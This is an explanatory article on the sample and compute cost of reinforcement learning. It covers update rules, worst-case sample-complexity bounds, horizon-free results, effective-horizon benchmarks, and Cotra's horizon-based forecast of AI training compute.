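# Why reinforcement learning costs more, or less, than simple estimates predict

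## What is counted when a system learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves at a task by trying actions and receiving rewards, which are numbers that score the results. Engineers have used it to build programs that play games better than any human and, more recently, to fine-tune large language models. It has a reputation for requiring a lot of experience and computation. Several kinds of formula predict how much experience a learner will need, but actual training runs can need orders of magnitude more or less. Part of the mismatch comes from learning itself, and part comes only from the choice of units, since a million steps, a thousand games and a week on a cluster can all describe the same run.

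Reinforcement learning is usually compared with supervised learning, in which somebody collects a fixed set of examples, each with its correct answer. A training program then adjusts a neural network's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) until the network's answers match the correct ones. The difference between the two methods is easier to see when both are applied to the same task.

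### Labelling digits with and without the labels

MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. In the supervised version of the task, the network takes an image and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. If the image is labeled 7, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to 7. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. This adjustment is called a gradient update, and it is usually averaged over a batch of images.

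In *Delightful Policy Gradient*, Osband (2026) trained a network to identify digits in images without showing it the labels. The network guesses by sampling from the probabilities it assigns to the ten digits, and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. A reward of 1 identifies the digit, but a reward of 0 rules out only the guess and leaves nine candidates, so on average the reward carries fewer bits than the label would. Osband compared this with supervised training, using the same architecture and optimiser, batches of 100 images, and averages over 100 random seeds. The supervised network learned fastest, the standard reward-based method was slower, and a modified rule of Osband's closed roughly half the gap between the two.

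Reinforcement learning also differs in that the learner creates its own data, though the digit example barely shows this. The network's guesses determine what feedback it gets, but they don't affect which image comes next. Researchers call such a problem a contextual bandit. In most reinforcement learning problems, the actions also change what comes next. A player that crashes on the first level of a game never reaches the second, so it collects no data about it.

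### Episodes, returns and values

StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game, is a convenient example of a task longer than one guess. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) uses it as one of its test environments. The player gets a reward of 1 for each enemy destroyed and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level.

A *time step* is one action and the response to it. In StarPilot, that is one choice of controls and the frame that follows. For a language model, it may be one token (a word or a piece of one) or one whole turn of a conversation, and a cost figure means little unless its author specifies which. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task. A StarPilot episode ends when the player's ship is destroyed or the level runs out. For a language model, an episode is typically one full answer to one problem. A *policy* is the rule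 that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. It is usually written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the network's parameters. In the digit task, the policy is the network that outputs the ten probabilities, and every episode lasts one time step.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some time step onward, often with later rewards marked down:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

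Here $r_t$ is the reward at time step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to a learner that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. Discounting therefore favours quick success, and it keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end.

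The *horizon* is the number of time steps over which an action's consequences count. A designer can set it by cutting the sum off after a fixed number of steps or by choosing a discount factor, as *TD or not TD* (2018) explains. A discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, so its horizon is only roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 for $\gamma = 0.999$. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call this number the effective horizon, but other authors use the term for quite different quantities.

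The *value function* $V(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$ if the learner keeps following its current policy. For a digit image, it is the probability of guessing right. In StarPilot, it is the expected number of points still to come, which nobody supplies, so the learner must also learn it from experience.

### Two update rules

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They look for parameters that make the expected return as large as possible, and they climb towards it in small steps:

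$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, U_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid H_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the action at time step $t$, $H_t$ is everything the learner has observed so far, and $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid H_t)$ is the probability the policy gave that action. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid H_t)$ has one number per parameter and gives a direction of change that makes the action more likely. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. $U_t$ is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected, often the return minus a baseline. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. As in supervised training, programs average the update over a batch.

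*Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026), which uses Osband's digit task, sets the baseline to the reward that the policy would expect if the labels followed its own probabilities. For an untrained network that gives each digit a probability of 10%, the baseline is 0.1, so a correct guess has an advantage of 0.9 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.1. Nine in ten of this network's guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess makes one wrong digit slightly less likely.

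The average reinforcement learning update for an image equals $p$ times the supervised update, where $p$ is the probability that the network guesses the correct digit. Setting the baseline to zero shows why, since this changes the noise in the update but not its average. A wrong guess then contributes nothing, and a right guess contributes the gradient of the log-probability of the correct digit, which is the supervised update. On average, an image that the network gets right one time in ten therefore receives a tenth of its supervised update, while an image that it gets right 99% of the time receives nearly all of it.

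Making more guesses per image does not fix this, because the shortfall is in the average direction, not in the noise around it. Osband checked this by training a network along the exact average direction, computed from the hidden labels. With a suitable baseline, the modified rule did as well from a single guess per image. So even without a sequence of actions or any delay, some of the disadvantage of learning from rewards does not come from noise, and a better algorithm can remove part of it.

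Temporal-difference learning trains the value function. The obvious way to learn values would be to wait until the episode ends and compare each forecast with the return that followed. Temporal-difference learning waits for one step only (or a few, in some variants). It compares the forecast with the reward that has just arrived plus the forecast from the next situation, and moves the first some way towards the second:

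$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta \, [\, r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \,]$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $s'$ is the next one, $r$ is the reward in between, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Suppose the StarPilot forecast is 5 points, the ship destroys an enemy for a reward of 1, and the forecast from the next frame is 6. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 6 = 6.94$, which is 1.94 above the old forecast. A learning rate of 0.1 then moves the forecast from 5 to about 5.19.

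With temporal-difference learning, the learner can update before the episode ends, and it avoids the large random variation of a long sum of rewards. But the target includes the learner's own forecast, which is wrong early in training. Many systems combine this method with the policy gradient by using the value function it learns as the baseline, a combination called actor-critic.

### Time steps, episodes, updates and compute

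*Time-step complexity* is the number of time steps of experience that a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Theorists define that level strictly. In Chi and colleagues' version, the complexity is the smallest number of samples that lets the learner find a policy whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value, whatever the starting situation. Experimenters more often choose a target score. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), another paper with the hidden-label digit task, reports that its own method reached 5% error after 1,600 gradient updates and Osband's after 2,200. Each update used one guess on each of 100 images, so the time-step counts are 160,000 and 220,000. A stricter threshold would have given larger counts for both methods.

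That conversion from updates to time steps was easy because the batch size never changed. In general, four counts can move separately:

- Time steps measure how much experience the learner collected.
- Episodes measure how many complete attempts it made.
- Gradient updates measure how many times the program changed the parameters.
- Compute measures the arithmetic, usually in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

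The number of updates can change independently of the number of time steps when a program stores old experience and trains on it again. The survey's pseudocode for one such method, Q-learning with a replay buffer, has separate loops for environment steps and gradient steps, so an engineer can lengthen the second without changing the first. Compute can also change independently of both counts. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, calculate it as FLOPs per frame multiplied by the number of frames, so a network that uses ten times as many FLOPs per frame needs ten times the compute for the same experience.

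The table compares two runs of 1,000 episodes each under two common ways of scheduling updates. Episodes last 10 steps in the first run and 10,000 in the second. Both runs are assumed to use one million FLOPs per time step.

| | 10 steps per episode | 10,000 steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Time steps | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Updates, at one per episode | 1,000 | 1,000 |
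| Updates, at one per 1,000 time steps | 10 | 10,000 |
| Compute (FLOPs) | 10 billion | 10 trillion |

If two runs each have 1,000 episodes, but the second run's episodes are 1,000 times as long, the second run needs 1,000 times as much experience and, at constant compute per step, 1,000 times as much compute. If the only reward is for success or failure at the end of each episode, both runs yield 1,000 rewards, but in the longer run the learner must use them to judge 1,000 times as many actions.

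### Why supervised costs are easier to forecast

In supervised learning the data is stationary: the examples come from the same source throughout training. A small experiment is therefore a fair sample of a large one. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a basic difference from reinforcement learning, where an agent's experience changes as its policy changes. The digit task is an exception because its images come from a fixed set.

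Supervised learning also has a target for every example, so a million examples provide a million corrections. Reinforcement learning has no such targets, even in the digit task. A reward scores the action the learner took but gives no direct information about the other actions, and in a long episode most time steps may have no reward.

Finally, supervised loss falls smoothly. For language models, cross-entropy follows a simple curve over several orders of magnitude of data, model size and compute, so engineers can extend the curve to predict the loss of a larger run. Mean episode return can rise slowly and then quickly, even while the underlying skill grows steadily. In StarPilot, as Hilton and colleagues point out, an agent needs some ability at aiming and dodging to reach a return of 5 or 10, but not much more skill to reach 15 or 20. This difference is the least universal of the three.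 In competitive games, for instance, ratings based on who beats whom often do improve smoothly.

The simple curve is usually a power law, $y = a x^b$, where $a$ is the *coefficient* and $b$ is the *exponent*. On logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line. The exponent is its slope, and the coefficient sets its height. Doubling the coefficient doubles $y$ at every value of $x$. The exponent determines how fast $y$ grows with $x$. When $x$ rises a hundredfold, $y$ rises tenfold if the exponent is 0.5 and a hundredfold if it is 1.

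Zheng and colleagues fitted a power law for the best network size, measured in FLOPs per frame, at a given compute budget. For StarPilot the coefficient was 5.3 and the exponent 0.44. For Craftax, another game whose levels a program generates, they were 0.53 and 0.43. The exponents are nearly equal, but at a budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs the formulas give a network for Craftax about one fifteenth the size of the one for StarPilot.

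A cost estimate with the right exponent but a coefficient ten times too low is ten times too low at every scale, and one good measurement can correct it. If the exponent is wrong, the error in the estimate grows the further one extrapolates. Using an exponent of 0.6 when the true value is 0.5 makes the estimate about 1.6 times too high after a hundredfold increase in $x$, and about 4 times too high after a millionfold increase.

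## Worst-case bounds and how they compare with measured cost

A sample-complexity bound is a theorem about a whole class of tasks, so unlike a power-law fit, it requires no finished runs. An upper bound of $N$ means that a particular algorithm, given $N$ samples from any task in the class, finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, except with some small probability $\delta$. A lower bound of $N$ means that every possible algorithm needs at least $N$ samples on some task in the class. When the two bounds match up to constant and logarithmic factors, theorists call the result the minimax rate. It is the number of samples the best algorithm needs on its hardest task, and an engineer's actual task may be far easier.

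### A small problem with a simulator

The best-understood class is the tabular Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state (situation) and the reward depend only on the current state and action. "Tabular" means that the learner can list every state and keep separate records for each. Theorists often simplify further by giving the learner a simulator, which takes any state and action and returns a random next state. The learner can then test any situation without first having to reach it. For this setting, Chi and colleagues give a minimax rate of order

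$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted shortfall from the best possible value. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

With $S = 10{,}000$, $A = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, there are 100,000 state-action pairs and $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ is a million, so the formula gives $10^{11}$ samples, or a million per pair. The largest possible value is 100, so $\varepsilon = 1$ allows the policy's value to fall short of optimal by 1% of that maximum. The sample count omits an unspecified constant and a logarithmic factor of about 21 when $\delta$ is 1%.

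A fairly simple algorithm reaches this rate. It draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, records how often each next state came up, and computes the best policy for the estimated model (after a tiny random change to the rewards, which helps the proof). Q-learning skips the model and updates its value estimates directly. In its plain form, it needs more samples by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which brings the total in the example to $10^{13}$. A task with four states and two actions is enough to force this extra factor, so a better proof could not remove it.

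Without a matching lower bound, a large exponent in an upper bound may reflect the difficulty of the proof more than the number of samples the algorithm needs. Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, list published upper bounds for methods that adjust the policy directly. Several are proportional to $SA/\varepsilon^2$, but the power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ ranges from 5 to 8, a millionfold difference at $\gamma = 0.99$. For tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$, an earlier guarantee for a policy-gradient method grew as $H^{41}$. Barua and Khodadadian prove an upper bound of $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ for a different variant, natural policy gradient, with a matching lower bound.

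Even a tight tabular rate is useless when states are images or texts. A greyscale image of 64 × 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about $10^{9864}$ possible values, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. The rate is proportional to the number of states, $S$, because the class includes tasks in which the states are unrelated, so experience in one doesn't help in another. Neural networks are useful because similar images usually call for similar actions, a regularity that is not reflected in the tabular formula.

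### The dispute over the horizon

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ suggests that cost grows with the cube of the horizon, but much of this growth arises because the largest possible value also grows with the horizon. If $\varepsilon$ stays at 1, raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times longer and the cost a thousand times higher. But the largest possible value also rises from 100 to 1,000, so $\varepsilon = 1$ now means an accuracy of 0.1% instead of 1%. Setting $\varepsilon = 10$ keeps the accuracy at 1%, and the cost then rises only tenfold, to $10^{12}$.

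In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal posed an open problem that removes this effect of scale by limiting the total reward of an episode to at most 1, whatever its length, and counting episodes instead of time steps. They asked whether the number of episodes needed must still grow polynomially with the horizon $H$, and conjectured that it must grow in proportion to $H$. The guarantee for every known algorithm grew at least that fast, which suggested they were right, but no known lower bound grew with $H$.

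In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) refuted the conjecture with an algorithm for which the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially in $\log H$. The algorithm starts from a finite list of candidate policies that contains a near-optimal one for every possible task. The list is enormous, but the number of episodes depends only on the logarithm of its length, because the algorithm reuses data. Once it has recorded what followed each action in each state, it can string those records together to simulate an episode of a policy it has never run. It collects a new episode only when the simulations would run out of records too often.

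Later work removed $H$ from the bound altogether. The first such bound, from 2021, was exponential in the number of states. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) replaced it with a polynomial one. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then brought the leading term down to the lower bound. The table applies these results to 10,000 states, 10 actions and an accuracy of 1% of the maximum total reward ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), ignoring constants and most logarithms.

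| Result | Episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | $S^5A^4/\varepsilon^3$, times powers of $\log H$ | $10^{30}$, times powers of $\log H$ |
| Later algorithm, still logarithmic in $H$ | $(SA/\varepsilon^2 + S^2A/\varepsilon)\log H$ | $10^{11} \times \log H$ |
| *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* | $S^9A^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{43}$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | $SA/\varepsilon^2 + S^8A^3/\varepsilon$ | $10^{37}$ |
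| Lower bound | $SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{9}$ |

The second row gives by far the best upper bound for a practical estimate, since $\log H$ is only about 14 even for episodes of a million steps. The bound of Zhou and colleagues matches the lower bound only when its first term outweighs its second, which in this example requires $\varepsilon$ below $10^{-30}$. Their result settles the theoretical question of whether the horizon has to appear at all, but it does not help with setting a budget.

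All of these results are measured in episodes. If a billion episodes are enough whatever their length, the learner needs $10^{11}$ time steps when an episode lasts 100 steps and $10^{13}$ when it lasts 10,000. The first figure equals the simulator estimate above because, at a fixed relative accuracy, the simulator rate is also $SA/\varepsilon^2$ multiplied by the horizon. So the cubic formula and the "horizon-free" results largely agree when expressed in the same units.

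The horizon-free results also assume that the environment follows the same rules at every step of the episode. A longer episode then provides more observations of the same rules, which makes up for the larger number of decisions. If the rules can change from step to step, each step adds something new to learn, and the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to $H$.

### Exponential costs with function approximation

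When there are too many states to list, the learner can describe each pair of a state and an action by $d$ numbers, called features, and estimate values from those. If the environment's dynamics are themselves linear in the features, the cost depends on $d$ instead of the number of states, as *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains. That is a strong assumption. A weaker one covers only the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$, the return to be expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards:

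$$Q^*(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot \theta$$

The learner knows the features $\phi$ and has to find the $d$ numbers in $\theta$. If it were given exact values of $Q^*$ as labels, this would be ordinary linear regression, and $d$ well-chosen examples would be enough to determine $\theta$.

In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies those labels. Without them, some tasks require a number of samples exponential in the smaller of $d$ and $H$, even with a simulator, as Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*. In their construction, each state offers a huge set of actions whose feature vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so trying one action reveals almost nothing about the rest. Random rewards arrive only at the last step, where the best action is better than the others by an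 exponentially small amount.

*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that learning without a simulator can still take exponentially many samples when that tiny difference is replaced by a fixed margin between the best and second-best actions in every state. In the paper's example, every action carries at least a 50% chance of leading to a dead end, and the learner gets information about the best action only by happening to choose it or by surviving to the last step. The probability of surviving 50 such steps is below $10^{-15}$. A simulator removes the difficulty of reaching the last step because it can start the learner there, and a polynomial number of samples is then enough.

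Even when a polynomial number of samples is enough, computation can be an obstacle. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for a related linear problem of this kind, computing time must grow exponentially with the number of features and the horizon, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they predict little about any particular game. Both sample-complexity constructions need exponentially many actions. With $d$ features, the fixed-margin construction has about $e^{d/288}$ actions, so 288 features allow only two actions and a million actions take about 4,000 features. The constructions also need randomness, because linear $Q^*$ is enough for efficient learning when both the rewards and the dynamics are deterministic.

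### Imitation as a supervised alternative

If an expert can demonstrate the task, the learner can avoid exploration. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a network to predict what the expert did in each demonstrated situation. The usual worry is that one early mistake takes the learner into situations the expert never visited, where it makes further mistakes. The standard analysis therefore bounds the shortfall from the expert by roughly $RH\log|\Pi|/n$, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of demonstrations.

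Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed the factor $H$ for experts that always take the same action in the same situation. They trained with the cross-entropy loss on the expert's actions. Summed over an episode, this loss is minus the log-probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions, so a low loss means the learner matches the expert over complete episodes, not only at single steps. With total reward capped at 1, lengthening episodes from 50 steps to 500 would require ten times as many demonstrations under the older bound but no additional demonstrations under the new one.

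The result requires the total reward to stay within a fixed range. If each step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $H$ and the horizon is again a linear factor. The set of candidate policies must include the expert's, and the set's complexity must not grow with the horizon, which in practice means using the same network at every step. Experts that act randomly are harder to imitate, and with rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the horizon.

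In experiments on a simulated walking robot, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps, the shortfall depended on the number of demonstrations and not on their length. On the Atari game BeamRider, it fell slightly as episodes got longer. Like the horizon-free bounds, these results count each demonstration once, although a longer one contains more labelled actions. They also leave out the exploration needed to train the experts, which in both experiments had learned by reinforcement learning.

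### Testing the bounds on real benchmarks

For a long time nobody could compare worst-case bounds with the amount of training measured on realistic tasks, because even the number of states in a typical game was unknown. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) introduced BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a suite of generated games that includes StarPilot) and 33 small grid worlds. The tasks have 3 to 18 actions and episodes of 10 to 200 steps. A program enumerated every reachable state, up to tens of millions in a task, so the optimal policy and the theoretical bounds could be computed exactly.

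They then ran two standard algorithms for five million time steps on each task. PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, and DQN is Q-learning with a neural network. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117. Both explore largely by acting at random. In the worst case, a learner that explores this way may have to try about half of all $A^T$ action sequences, where $T$ is the number of steps and $A$ is the number of actions.

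Surprisingly, in 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would have the highest average return if every later action in the episode were chosen at random. PPO solved 80 of those 104 tasks, but only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a simple planner, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). It has two settings, a lookahead of $k$ steps and a number of trials $m$, and it builds a plan one action at a time:

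1. From the start of an episode, play the actions already in the plan.
2. Try every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions, following each one with random actions until the episode ends.
3. Repeat this $m$ times for each sequence and average the returns.
4. Add the first action of the best sequence to the plan, and start again for the next position.

There are $T$ positions to fill, $A^k$ sequences to try at each, $m$ trials per sequence and $T$ time steps per trial, so the total is $T^2A^km$ time steps. The *effective horizon* is the exponent that results from writing this cost as a power of $A$:

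$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min_k \left( k + \log_A m_k \right), \qquad \text{cost} = T^2 A^{H_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $m_k$ is the smallest number of trials that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy with lookahead $k$. For a task with 50 steps and three actions, where one step of lookahead and 1,000 trials suffice, the effective horizon is about 7.3 and GORP uses 7.5 million time steps. This effective horizon is unrelated to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also called the effective horizon, and to the "effective horizon length" in Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of AI training costs.

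Delaying the reward does not necessarily lengthen the effective horizon. If every correct action earns a point immediately, the effective horizon is short however long the episode is. It is just as short if all the points are awarded at the end, because each correct action still raises the average return from random play. But if only one complete sequence of actions earns any reward, random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is about as long as the episode.

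For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives an upper bound of about 180 million time steps for learning. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. The bound is more than a hundred times too high, but the worst-case formula gives about $10^{25}$.

The table compares bounds for PPO across the dataset. The rank correlation shows how well a bound orders the solved tasks by measured cost. The typical error is the median factor by which the bound overestimated or underestimated that cost. The last column shows how often a cut-off on the bound correctly predicted whether PPO would solve a task; always guessing "yes" would be right 61% of the time.

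| Predictor of PPO's cost | Rank correlation | Typical error | Success predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, about $TA^T/2$ | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Planning window (ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps) | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Strategic exploration, $SAT$ | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
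| DQN's measured cost | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

Of the theoretical bounds, the strategic-exploration bound is closest to the measured values in absolute terms, but it is barely useful for ranking the tasks. It applies to algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states, which PPO does not do. The effective horizon ranks tasks about as well as an actual run of DQN, but it is typically off by a factor of 31, which is far too much for setting a budget.

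It also predicted the effects of changes to training with some success. When Laidlaw and colleagues added intermediate rewards to the grid worlds, the predicted and measured changes in PPO's cost had a correlation of 0.48. For PPO runs that started from a pre-trained policy, the correlation was 0.57. These correlations are moderate, but most of the older bounds don't account for either change.

The effective horizon is hard to use as a forecast, mainly because computing it requires the complete table of states, and anyone with that table can already compute the optimal policy. The measure also leaves out generalisation, the ability to reuse in one state what worked in a similar one.

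### Extending the idea to random environments

GORP learns a fixed list of actions, so it fails when the same actions can lead to different states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced SQIRL, which replaces the list with a neural network. For each position in the episode, SQIRL plays its learned policy up to that point and acts randomly afterwards. It then trains the network by ordinary supervised regression to predict the return from the state and the action. For a lookahead longer than one step, it repeats the regression, using the reward plus the best predicted value of the next state as the target. The policy for that position chooses the action with the highest prediction, and SQIRL moves on to the next position.

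To test it, they made the BRIDGE tasks random by adding a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the previous action. Within five million time steps, PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP only 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed. They also compared how many time steps each pair of algorithms needed on the tasks both solved. The rank correlation was 0.83 between SQIRL and PPO, 0.56 between SQIRL and DQN, and 0.48 between PPO and DQN. This is good evidence that the standard algorithms succeed on these benchmarks because random play reveals which actions are good. It is weaker evidence about tasks where SQIRL fails, since PPO or DQN solves some of those too.

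The comparison overstates SQIRL's efficiency. For every task, the researchers tried SQIRL with lookaheads from one to five steps and searched for the smallest number of trials that worked, but they tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding the other algorithms, not as a practical replacement.

A single state can also make the theoretical guarantee much weaker. For random environments the effective horizon becomes $k + \log_A(1/\Delta^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in estimated value between the best action and the next best, over all states and time steps. With ten actions, one step of lookahead and a smallest difference of 0.01, the effective horizon is 5. If just one state has a difference of 0.0001, the effective horizon rises to 9 and the bound becomes 10,000 times larger, even if the learner hardly ever visits that state.

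## Multiplying the cost by the length of the horizon

Worst-case bounds are little help for estimating how much computation it would take to train a system that nobody has built, because nobody can list its states. Forecasters have used a cruder method. They estimate how many data points a network of the right size needs, then multiply by the time it takes to get useful feedback on each one. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used this method to estimate the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, roughly a system that would make the economy grow ten times faster.

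### Cotra's formula

The estimate is a product of three factors:

$$\text{training FLOPs} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is a second of activity at about human speed. $P$ is the number of parameters, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points needed to train them, according to a power law based on earlier machine-learning results. $H$ is the *effective horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds in one data point.

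Cotra defines the effective horizon length as the amount of data the model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. A language model that predicts the next token gets a score on every token, so its horizon may be close to one token. Delayed, rare, or noisy rewards lengthen the horizon, as do randomness in the environment and situations that seldom occur but matter a lot. Two tasks with the same discount factor can therefore have very different effective horizon lengths.

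Cotra assumed that doubling $H$ doubles the training data. Part of this follows from the definition of $H$. If judging each change takes twice as much data and the number of changes stays the same, the total doubles. The remaining assumption is that the number of data points, $KP^{\alpha}$, does not depend on $H$.

One of her examples is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a network of about 3 billion parameters, somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, that uses $10^{11}$ FLOPs per subjective second. With $K = 1{,}700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, it needs about 65 billion data points. People take hours to learn a game, so she set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. The total is about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, which she priced at $200 million. With a one-second horizon, the same formula gives about $60,000.

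For transformative AI, Cotra considered three ranges of horizon and combined each with her estimates of the other factors.

| Horizon category | Median horizon | Median training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | $10^{31}$ |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ |
| Long | 1 year | $10^{38}$ |

The compute estimates span a factor of ten million, and the horizon, $H$, accounts for most of that range. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She argued that the horizon could be years long because a transformative system would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so it might take a similar amount of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

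### The objection to a straight line

A reader of the draft asked why the relationship should be linear. He thought the effective horizon length resembled the best batch size for training, and he expected the amount of data to depend on that in a more complicated way, perhaps exponentially, logarithmically or through some other function. He suggested spreading the forecast's uncertainty over several of these possibilities.

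Cotra agreed that this uncertainty was important. She said it had implicitly led her to give more weight to the short-horizon estimate and to the possibility that training would take more computation than any of her estimates. But she predicted that computation would grow linearly with the horizon in clean artificial cases. For instance, she expected that inserting a blank frame after every normal frame of an Atari game would double the computation needed for training.

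That example is convincing but narrow. The blank frames add no decisions or new situations, so the learner should need the same number of games, as in the horizon-free bounds, though each game has twice as many frames. An engineer could also undo the doubling by having the program skip the blank frames. In most longer tasks the extra steps matter, so the example doesn't apply to them.

### Deriving the cost of a longer horizon

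Hilton and colleagues derived the effect of the horizon for a simplified problem. At every time step the environment draws a new situation at random, regardless of what happened before, and the episode never ends. An action therefore affects only the reward that comes immediately after it. The learning algorithm isn't given this information and credits each action with the whole discounted return.

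All the rewards after the first are noise as far as the action is concerned. The value function soon learns their average, and subtracting it leaves a random error $\epsilon$ with a mean of zero. The rewards are independent, so their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its discount:

$$\text{Var}(\epsilon) = (\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^6 + \dots)\,\text{Var}(r) = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\,\text{Var}(r)$$

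Hilton and colleagues express the discount factor through a horizon length $h$, with $\gamma = 1 - 2/(h+1)$. With this choice, the average delay of the discounted rewards is $(h-1)/2$ steps, the same as in an undiscounted sum over $h$ steps. For long horizons, $h$ is about twice the $1/(1-\gamma)$ that other researchers use. Since $\gamma$ also equals $(h-1)/(h+1)$, the fraction simplifies:

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{(h-1)^2}{(h+1)^2-(h-1)^2} = \frac{(h-1)^2}{4h} = \frac{1}{4}\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

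At $h = 1$ this is zero, because the learner then credits each action with its own reward only. The error $\epsilon$ enters the policy-gradient update as part of the advantage. It is independent of the action, so its effect simply adds to the variance that was already there, and the covariance of the update is approximately

$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance the update would have if the learner assigned credit perfectly, and $\Pi$ measures the extra noise from imperfect credit assignment. Both are matrices with a row and a column for each parameter, and neither depends on $h$. Hilton and colleagues sketch a proof using informal approximations, including that the value function has already learned the average of the later rewards.

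The trace of a covariance matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total variance over all parameters. The table shows the total for invented traces of 10 for $\Sigma$ and 1 for $\Pi$.

| Horizon $h$ | Total variance | Cost relative to $h = 1$ | Cost if strictly proportional to $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| 256 | 264 | 26 | 256 |
| 4,096 | 4,104 | 410 | 4,096 |

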